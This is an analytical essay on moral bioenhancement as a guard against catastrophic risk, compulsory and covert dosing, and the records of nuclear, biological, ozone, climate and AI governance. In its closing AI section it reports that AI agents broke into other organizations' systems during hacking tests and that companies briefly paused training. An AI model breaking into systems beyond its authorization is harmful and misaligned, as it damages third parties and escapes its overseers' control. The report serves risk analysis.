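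Schaefer is right that making one good decision can be easier than always behaving well. A society that behaves responsibly in nine years out of ten has only a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so for fifty years in a row. If it used one of its good years to cut its yearly chance of failure to 1 per cent, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through the next fifty. Individuals do this too, such as the smokers another reader of the post mentioned, who can't resist cigarettes all day but can decide to use nicotine patches.

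Enhancement would take more than one decision, though. Voters would have to fund it, scientists to design it, officials to approve it and somebody to monitor it for decades. If each of the four had an independent 80 per cent chance of doing the job well, the chance that all four would succeed would be about 41 per cent.

Selfish people might help fund some kinds of moral enhancement. A selfish man has little reason to take a pill that reduces his own aggression, but he has good reason to want his neighbours to take it. He might therefore vote for a law that gives it to everyone, himself included, much as a selfish fisherman might vote for a catch quota. But he has no selfish reason to pay for a drug that makes voters care about people born in 2200, because their concern would raise his taxes without benefiting him.

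Schaefer also suggested starting with weak treatments that shift people's inclinations by a few percentage points, as education might. A slightly better generation could then choose the next step. One reader imagined this happening without a central plan. Hospitals, banks and police forces would prefer to hire enhanced people, so applicants would take the treatment to get the job, and would then also be better voters and parents. Another reader objected that employers might want loyalty, electorates might want patriotism and governments might want the right ideology, and that each could call the trait it wanted "moral".

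### Compulsory, voluntary or secret

Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancement should probably be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water" (quoted in the 2014 review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*), because the people who most need it are the least likely to choose it. They have since moved away from this position, as *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* notes, but their reasoning still has force.

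To work against would-be mass murderers, the treatment would have to be obligatory almost everywhere. On the assumptions used earlier for a Type-1 technology, even a perfect treatment that reached 90 per cent of would-be mass murderers would lower the chance of devastation only from about 65 to 48 per cent. Gibson (2022), in *Too Clever for Our Own Good*, thinks it practically impossible to get every world leader to agree to universal treatment, because they cannot agree even about climate change. He suggests it may be unnecessary, because people pick up attitudes from those around them and the untreated might behave better in a kinder society. That seems plausible for tax evasion but less so for mass murder, because most mass murderers already have decent neighbours.

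Rakić and Ćirković want treatment to be voluntary because they regard freedom as an essential part of being human, so destroying it would itself do people some existential harm. They add that a mechanism of repression becomes more likely to cause disaster the longer it exists, even if nobody misuses it at first. If a government had a 1 per cent chance each year of abusing its power to alter minds, the chance of abuse within a century would be 63 per cent. But the 2014 review quotes Bronstein, who doubts that the public would be willing to undergo treatment voluntarily.

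People have also used comparisons with public health to justify abuses such as forced sterilization. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, whom officials had classed as feeble-minded on evidence that historians now reject. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Only one of the nine justices dissented. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws, despite having elections, courts and a free press.

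Some philosophers would make moral enhancement compulsory only for psychopaths. Part of the appeal, as *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* explains, is that the state already punishes such people. Sirgiovanni and Garasic (2020), in *The moral bioenhancement of psychopaths*, describe an argument by Baccarini and Malatesti that coercion is justified if it follows from reasons the psychopath already has. For example, a man who cares only about himself may still want to stay out of prison. But this approach would be a poor protection against catastrophe. If about 1 per cent of adults are psychopaths, as researchers often estimate, the programme would have to treat tens of millions of people and would still miss attackers who care deeply about a cause.

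The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield goes further. In *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2019), he argues that if moral enhancement is compulsory, people should not know they are receiving it. He regards a compulsory programme as a matter of public health, and claims that a secret one would better serve the values that govern public health, including liberty, utility and equality. One attraction of secrecy is that the programme would not have to punish or restrain people who refused, as an open one would, because people would not know there was a treatment to refuse.

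Alexander Zambrano replied in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, questioning whether moral enhancement belongs to public health and arguing that Crutchfield had overlooked two reasons why an open programme would respect autonomy better than a covert one. Crutchfield rejected both criticisms in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). A person who knows about a compulsory treatment can at least protest, campaign for its repeal or leave the country, and these options seem to be a large part of why autonomy matters in politics.

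In his later book, *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), Crutchfield argues unconditionally that everyone should receive such a substance without their knowledge. Part of his case is that people cannot work out how to promote the public good, but that would also apply to the officials who chose the substance. Those officials would also struggle to learn from mistakes, because doctors who did not know their patients were taking a drug would not report its side effects.

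In 1953 the CIA began a programme in which it secretly gave people LSD. One of them, the army scientist Frank Olson, fell to his death from a hotel window nine days after being dosed. The director of the CIA had most of the records destroyed in 1973, and the public learned of the programme only in the mid-1970s. So officials can keep a small programme secret for twenty years, and can behave very badly in the meantime. A programme to dose a whole country would be harder to hide. If a thousand people knew about it, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of staying secret for a year and less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret for five. If it were exposed, many people would probably refuse vaccines as well.

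The three kinds of programme therefore require very different things of the state:

| Programme | What the state has to do | Who could stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | License the treatment and make companies publish honest results | Any user, if the effects wear off |
| Compulsory and open | Treat everyone for decades and punish those who refuse | Voters, judges and journalists |
| Compulsory and covert | Treat everyone and deceive voters, judges and journalists | Only the people who run it |

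The last column gets worse as the programme reaches more of the people it is meant for.

### Harris and the freedom to do wrong

John Harris objects to moral enhancement even if nobody misuses it. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, he describes the gap between knowing the good and doing it as "a region entirely inhabited by freedom". Laws and moral arguments give people reasons not to do wrong but leave them able to do it. Harris fears that enhancement would make wrongdoing impossible, and he sees no virtue in doing right without a choice.

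Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine their choices, a treatment would only change some of those causes, so that people more often did what they believed to be right. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a choice, no treatment could be fully effective, because people would still be free to act against it. An honest woman may find it psychologically impossible to rob a friend, but nobody thinks this makes her less free than a thief.

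This is a good answer for treatments that strengthen ordinary motives. Persson and Savulescu also defend something much more extreme, the *God Machine*, an imaginary computer that reads everyone's thoughts. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes his mind without his noticing. It does nothing about petty theft or tax evasion, so people could still learn from smaller wrongs. They don't expect anyone to build it, and they don't count it as moral enhancement, because it leaves people's motives as they were. (For a similar reason Sparrow (2013), in *Better living through chemistry*, observes that a sedative gas can stop an assault without morally enhancing anybody.)

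Persson and Savulescu argue that most people would stay free even under the God Machine. Harris compares their situation to being in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Persson and Savulescu accept the comparison but say that someone who wants to stay in the room, and never tries the door, stays there freely. Likewise, someone who decides against murder for his own reasons does so freely, even though the machine would have stopped him if he had chosen otherwise. Those it does stop lose some freedom, but Persson and Savulescu think this matters very little compared with the harm their victims would have suffered. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, still doubts that anything could be a moral enhancement if it denied people the possibility of choosing to try to be good.

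Harris also asks who would regulate the machine, which is the more important question for safety. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people, would be permanently forbidden, and others permanently permitted. If assembly members were about to change these rules, the machine would change their minds. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by saying that Germany democratically elected Hitler in 1933. In fact, his party never won a majority in a free election. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, though a heavily intimidated parliament did then vote him dictatorial powers.

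Unimproved people would have to write the irrevocable lists. Nearly half of the men who drafted the American constitution in 1787 owned slaves, and one of the few things they protected from amendment, until 1808, was the slave trade. If they had been able to give a God Machine a permanent list, members of Congress might have been unable even to decide to ban the trade.

The freedom to do wrong has a practical value that doesn't depend on any theory of free will. Americans who helped slaves to escape were breaking federal law, and many of their neighbours thought them wicked. A treatment that prevented people from doing what most others considered wrong would have stopped them. This is a strong reason to distrust any broad programme for good behaviour. It has less force against a treatment that prevents only mass murder, because very few people will ever come to believe that releasing a plague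 was right.

In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson describe an easier case. They argue that a treatment that restricts a person's freedom to do wrong can still preserve her autonomy if she chooses it herself and it weakens a desire that was restricting her autonomy. A man who hates his violent rages might be an example. They add that treatment could sometimes be justified even if it undermined autonomy, but then someone other than the patient would have to judge when it was justified.

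### Changes that are hard to undo

Fabiano supports moral enhancement in principle, but he worries about *deep moral enhancement*, which would change fundamental traits enough to make people fit for their technology. He argues that these traits have complicated causes and are hard to study, partly because people have to study their own morality from the inside. An intervention is therefore likely to have unexpected effects, as in his example of a drug that makes individuals cooperate but groups fight.

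He also argues that deep moral enhancement may reinforce itself and be hard to reverse, because it changes people's motives. People harmed by a bad tax still want what they wanted before, so they can vote to repeal it. But if a treatment made people too loyal to their country, they would probably see the change as an improvement, be more willing to accept a second dose if the government asked them to, and be more inclined to regard its critics as traitors.

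This weakens Schaefer's case for small steps. If each step had a 5 per cent chance of introducing a fault that nobody afterwards wanted to correct, ten steps would have about a 40 per cent chance of introducing at least one. A society could leave some people untreated and require their consent before each new step, so that somebody still judged the results by the original standards. But that would give a veto to the people whose judgement the programme was meant to improve on.

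Rakić and Ćirković would trust the enhanced much further. They want to create morally enhanced "post-persons", who would make better moral judgements than we do and act on them. They conclude that we would have a duty to accept those judgements, even if post-persons thought it right to wipe us out. They consider this unlikely, since post-persons would presumably feel some obligation to the people who made them. The conclusion may follow if post-persons are morally better than us, but unimproved people could not easily tell a morally superior being from a very clever one with a persuasive theory and a terrible blind spot. By promising to defer to it, they would give up their last protection against having made it badly.

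As a safeguard, Fabiano proposes guiding the whole project with a framework that meets five requirements. It should work in practice despite uncertainty about which moral theory is right. It should fit the psychological evidence, keep traits in the correct balance, and preserve people's identity. It should also account for practical matters, such as effects that appear only when a whole society changes. Identity matters to him because people want to live in a better world themselves, and he thinks a better world inhabited by radically altered versions of them would only partly satisfy that wish.

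He believes that some form of virtue theory, which starts from what a good character is like, could meet these requirements. In Aristotle's version, a virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. A programme based on this idea would aim for the right amount of sympathy or loyalty, directed at the right people, rather than as much as possible.

This would protect against the crudest mistakes. But somebody still has to decide what the right amount is and who the right people are, and people can apply a theory of the virtues without being virtuous. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. A programme he designed might have produced brave, generous and temperate citizens who saw nothing wrong with owning other people, and it might have removed the discontent that could have led their descendants to recognise the wrong.

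### Who might capture enhancement

A government that understands virtue may still prefer to make people obedient. Dictators depend on soldiers who are willing to shoot. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, was dead within three days. Suppose a ruler needs ten army units to fire on protesters, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. All ten will obey only about 11 per cent of the time. A loyalty drug could greatly improve the ruler's odds even if it worked imperfectly and was given only to soldiers. If it cut each unit's chance of refusing to 2 per cent, all ten would obey about 82 per cent of the time.

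Rakić and Ćirković list other technologies they expect to help tyrants more than their opponents. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that greatly extended lifespans would spare totalitarian regimes the crises that follow a leader's death. A free country could still ban treatments that make people loyal and forbid its army to use them. But less scrupulous neighbours might use them, and a government that feared their obedient soldiers would be tempted to do the same.

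A different problem with cognitive enhancement is that a wealthy group could keep the benefits to itself without deceiving or coercing anybody. Suppose only the richest 1 per cent of families enhance their children, and that both groups of children would have the same average IQ without enhancement. The table shows what share of people with an IQ above 145 would come from those families.

| Gain in IQ points | Share of people above 145 who come from the enhanced 1 per cent |
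|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 6 | 3% |
| 15 | 15% |
| 30 | 54% |

Embryo selection might raise IQ by roughly six points under good conditions, so the methods now on sale could not create a ruling caste. If one percent of the population gained 30 points, however, that group would include more than half of all exceptionally able people, and probably a large share of judges, scientists and company founders. Its members would also be well placed to decide whether anyone else should have the treatment.

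The obvious reply is to give everyone access. If a treatment cost $20,000 per birth, the United States could offer it for all of its roughly 3.6 million births a year for about $72 billion, or around 1 per cent of federal spending. Many parents would still refuse, especially if it required IVF, and poor countries could not afford it. But a gap that people can choose to close is less dangerous than one that an elite keeps them from closing. Broad access would not stop a ruler from using enhancement to make citizens loyal, since such a ruler would willingly treat everyone for free.

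Others would introduce enhancement slowly, so that any harms appear while few people have been enhanced. This is sensible, but it conflicts with giving everyone access. If only a few thousand children a year could have the treatment, and clinics sold it to the highest bidders, the rich would get a decades-long head start.

A lottery could reduce the conflict. In 2008 the state of Oregon had about 10,000 places in a public health insurance programme and nearly 90,000 people who wanted them, so it drew names at random. This was fair to the applicants and let researchers measure what the insurance did by comparing winners with losers. A lottery for enhancement would have both benefits, and the losers would form an untreated group of the kind Fabiano's argument seems to require. It would work only if officials didn't rig the draw to favour their own children.

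### What would have to exist first

Every safeguard described here depends on some institution. Regulators would have to publish bad results as well as good ones. Courts would have to protect people who refused treatment, journalists would have to be free to investigate secret doses, and voters would have to be able to remove a government that wanted them docile. A compulsory programme to stop mass murderers would also need nearly every country to take part, and inspectors to check that each one was using the agreed drug and not one that made people obedient. Governments able to arrange all this could use the same trust and inspectors to control laboratories and DNA orders, without waiting for anyone to invent the drug.

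The circularity Andersson describes therefore applies almost completely to a compulsory worldwide programme. Only a very trustworthy authority could run such a programme safely, and a world with such an authority would already have most of what the programme was meant to provide.

This circularity is much less of a problem for a mild, voluntary treatment whose effects wear off. A country can supervise a medicine reasonably well without being fit to hold a technology that could kill billions, because it can withdraw a bad medicine after a few hundred people have suffered. Citizens who cared slightly more about the future might help such a country in important ways, by passing better laws and noticing sooner when an inspector was taking bribes. But the treatment would do little about the apocalyptic residual, whose members would not ask for it.

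Persson and Savulescu could fairly answer that good institutions decay, and that better people would maintain them for longer. But people improved by genetic methods would need at least a generation to grow up, and until then unimproved people would have to keep the institutions honest.

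## How institutions have handled dangerous technologies

People of ordinary character have held nuclear weapons for 81 years. They have also had to deal with biological weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and fuels that warm the climate. How far these cases support trust in institutions depends on why things went well or badly. If everyone wanted to keep a treaty anyway, its success is little evidence that a government would keep one it would gain from breaking. Similarly, a navy deserves little credit for avoiding a disaster that one of its sailors happened to prevent.

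### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that an American president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are still only nine and, as far as Bostrom knows, no terrorist group has ever had a nuclear bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested a nuclear bomb keep their weapons, provided that they worked towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear plants. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. No country has tested its first bomb while still a member.

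Most members had selfish reasons to keep their promise. Bombs are expensive and may prompt a neighbour to build some too, and many of the countries best able to make them were already under American protection. The treaty probably helped mainly by reassuring each country that its neighbours were not building bombs, which works only if inspectors would notice a secret programme. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had been running a large one, partly at a site the IAEA visited regularly. Governments then drafted wider inspection powers, but left each country free to decide whether to accept them.

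Fear of retaliation can't fully explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using one, though neither opponent had nuclear weapons. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, President Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to atomic bombing. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that such reluctance gradually became a rule that leaders felt bound to follow. If she is right, one of the most important restraints on nuclear weapons began partly with a few people's revulsion and operates without inspectors.

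### Two close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American forces were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns aboard the Soviet submarines near Cuba. In the best-known account, from an officer on B-59, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, persuaded him not to fire it.

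Arkhipov described the incident at a conference in Moscow in 1997. The National Security Archive says his account implicitly confirms that the captain could have used the torpedo that night. By 1997 Arkhipov was the only eyewitness to what had happened on the conning tower, so it is hard to know how close the captain came to using it.

Arkhipov was chief of staff of a group of four submarines, each with a nuclear torpedo, and he could travel on only one. Persson and Savulescu could fairly cite him to show how much good character matters. Those who trust institutions could answer that no navy should give a nuclear weapon to an exhausted crew that can't reach its commanders.

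The other incident ended safely for less personal reasons. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. The National Security Archive reports that eight minutes later NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, concluded that an attack was under way. According to Kimball (2019), who runs the Arms Control Association, American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency command plane took off. The warning was false, and its apparent cause, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, was routine testing of an overworked computer system.

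Radars and satellites that did not depend on the faulty computer had detected nothing. Suppose two warning systems each raise a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If they fail independently, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Most of that protection disappears if the systems share a computer, and some disappears if a crisis has already led everyone to expect an attack.

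Three more malfunctions followed within months, and the defense secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". Sources disagree about when an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive says it happened in November 1979, while Kimball says it happened on 3 June 1980, when the computers were showing 2,200 missiles.

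### What eighty quiet years can show

If either incident had led to a war that killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom point out that people can only observe that their species has survived so far, whether extinction was very unlikely or they were lucky. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to argue that people therefore tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

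Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher looked only for people who had lived to 100. But if he had picked ten young people at random and they had all lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that whether we could easily have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself. On his view, estimating a catastrophic risk from a long history is much like tossing a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads.

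Thomas seems to be right, but the nuclear record is still too short to be very reassuring. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, give a method for working out which risks a quiet record rules out. At a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of getting through *t* years is e^(−μt). One can reject any rate that would have made the actual record too improbable. If "too improbable" means less than one chance in ten, then 80 quiet years rule out only rates above 2.303/80, or about 2.9 per cent a year. (The 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10.)

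| Reject a rate if the quiet record had a chance of less than | Highest yearly rate left by 80 years | Highest yearly rate left by 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.9% | 1 in 87,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.8% | 1 in 43,000 |
| 1 in a million | 17% | 1 in 14,000 |

The last column shows how well the method works for natural hazards such as asteroids, which *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say no similar guarantee is possible for dangers our ancestors did not face.

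Hellman's estimate of 1 per cent a year passes every test in the middle column, since a world with that risk had nearly even odds of avoiding nuclear war until now. Even the weakest test would rule it out only after 230 years without nuclear war, in about 2175. Someone who thought in 1945 that 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent were equally likely should still give the higher figure a probability of about one in three.

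Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked how much survivorship bias could distort their results. In their simplest model, it changed the limits by less than a factor of two. When the risk is very high, the few who survive long enough to study it usually do so early, and so have only a short record to study. The same applies to nuclear weapons, since people were asking within months of Hiroshima whether civilization would survive them. If the yearly risk had been 50 per cent, most of the people who ever asked would have had only a year or two to look back on. Many nuclear wars would also leave survivors able to count them.

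Historians have more close calls to study than wars. Suppose there had been eight serious close calls since 1945. The world would have had a 43 per cent chance of avoiding war in all eight if each carried a 10 per cent risk of it, and a 92 per cent chance if each carried a 1 per cent risk. So even with a complete list of incidents, we would not know much about how dangerous each one was. The list probably isn't complete, because governments kept some incidents secret for decades.

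### Arms control in 2026

A nuclear war today would probably involve far fewer weapons than one in the 1980s. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on missiles at high alert. The total is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, but SIPRI expects it to start rising in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

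New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010. It allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and to inspect the other's sites so that neither had to rely on trust. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) describes how the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty's expiry left the two countries without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. SIPRI notes that the public also lost the official figures the two sides had published under the treaty.

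Each government has a reason for not agreeing to new limits. Vladimir Putin offered to keep the old ones for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a treaty that included China. China has about 620 warheads, roughly a sixth of the American stockpile, and sees no reason to accept limits alongside countries that have so many more. It is also expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, which gives the United States a reason to want more weapons.

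The Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain as well. Its members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference in May 2026, the third such failure in a row. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites with the stated aim of preventing proliferation. The attacks ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring there, so SIPRI concludes that they undermined that aim.

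On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

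Leaders have recently shown more restraint than the poor state of nuclear treaties would suggest. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. A few weeks later Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with smuggled drones, damaging about a third of them by some reports, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But this restraint depends on a few leaders understanding what is happening. Matt Korda, a researcher at SIPRI, warns that leaders in increasingly authoritarian states may not receive accurate information in a crisis.

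### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 190 members but no inspectors. The United States had given up its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons were enough for deterrence. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, joined it, and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, much of the work under cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat.

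In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The West began to learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

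Soviet leaders had little reason to obey the convention. Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too, and nobody had the right to inspect Soviet laboratories. Inspectors might have missed the programme anyway, because equipment for growing anthrax can look much like equipment for making vaccines. Colleagues may notice a scientist who is planning an attack alone, but when the state itself is breaking the rules and punishes informers, thousands of colleagues may say nothing.

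By 2023, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared. They were less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, and by 2016 its programme appeared to be gone, but investigators later found that it had used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

Governments spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the system would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats. In 2025, negotiators working to strengthen the convention began drafting a text but stalled over procedure. That year, the United States proposed using AI for verification and invited other countries to join the project. Ord has pointed out that the convention's annual budget is smaller than that of an average McDonald's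 restaurant.

Historians know of no large-scale biological attack since Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War. The Biological Weapons Convention may have strengthened the taboo against such attacks, but germs are also hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them. A state that could vaccinate its own people against an engineered virus would have less reason to worry about infecting them.

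### Why ozone was easier

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a safer coolant for refrigerators, because they were not poisonous and did not burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were rising into the stratosphere and would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing that loss.

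The Montreal Protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments banned them almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the protocol covers. The concentration of CFC-11, one of the most important, is about a fifth lower than at its peak in the early 1990s. It falls slowly because the gas lasts for decades. A United Nations scientific assessment published in January 2023 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

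Countries had unusually good incentives to join the Montreal Protocol. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses an American government estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion. The estimate put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. Even if it overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still have far exceeded the cost of acting alone. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they soon found substitutes. Members also stopped trading the chemicals with countries outside the agreement and paid poorer countries to switch, so there was little to gain by staying out.

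Members could also detect violations without entering a factory. Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018) found from air samples that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell back. Air sampling could not, however, detect a virus stored in a laboratory freezer.

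Luck also played a part, since nobody had chosen chlorine to protect the ozone layer. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry could have developed similar compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively. He thought the world would then have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s.

### Climate and the restraint of democracies

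Carbon dioxide lacks most of these advantages.

| | CFCs | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | A few dozen chemical companies | Nearly everyone who burns fuel |
| Substitutes | Ready within a few years for most uses | Cheap for electricity, but not for flying or cement |
| Where the benefit of a cut goes | Largely to people already alive, including those who pay | Mostly to other countries and later generations |

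In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2 degrees and to try to limit it to 1.5. Each country sets its own target, and the agreement has no penalty for missing it. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the United Nations Environment Programme put greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at a record 57.7 billion tonnes. It expected about 2.8 degrees of warming this century under the policies then in force, or about 2.3 to 2.5 degrees if countries kept all their promises. To stay on course for 2 degrees, emissions in 2035 would have to be about 35 per cent below their 2019 level, which means cutting them by roughly 4 per cent every year. In 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5 per cent, then rose most of the way back the following year.

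Britain's record on greenhouse gas emissions seems to count against Persson and Savulescu's argument that democracies can't restrain themselves for the sake of foreigners and the unborn. Parliament voted for legally binding cuts in 2008 with almost no opposition, and emissions within the country are now about half what they were in 1990. Some of the fall occurred because factories moved abroad, but much of it came from replacing coal, and Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024.

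Voters have been less willing to accept costs they can see. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, France dropped a fuel tax increase after the "yellow vest" protests of 2018, and Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in 2025. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Democracies seem able to make large cuts in emissions when the costs are hidden or new technology keeps them low, but they often drop policies that visibly raise fuel bills. China, which is not a democracy, emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide, so other forms of government have not solved the problem either.

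Before the Paris Agreement, forecasts for this century were around 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming. Cheap solar power contributed a good deal to the fall to 2.8, and early subsidies in Germany and mass production in China helped make it cheap. Those subsidies required some concern for the future, but much less than voters would need to accept high fuel prices for decades.

### Frontier AI

AI companies have been trying to restrain themselves while competing for a very large prize. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his essay on society's lack of maturity in January 2026. The next month, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One would expect this of an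 agreement without inspection, where each side fears losing if it alone keeps its word.

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training that summer, after their models had broken into other organizations' systems. In July, during a test of hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks and, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our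 alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

These pauses show that companies will sometimes give up time and money for safety when no law requires it. But the pauses lasted only weeks, each company decided for itself when to resume, and both companies had already suffered an embarrassing failure.

The European Union has more power to compel AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to withdraw one, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. If the company thought it had a 50 per cent chance of being caught, it would expect to lose at most $750 million, which may be less than it would gain by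 releasing a model ahead of its rivals. An order to withdraw the model might deter it more. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

The United States has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of board members to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

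Countries could check some kinds of AI development more easily than they can check biological research, because the largest models need enormous data centres. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The Korea Times reports no agreement on what the guardrails would be or on who would inspect the data centres.
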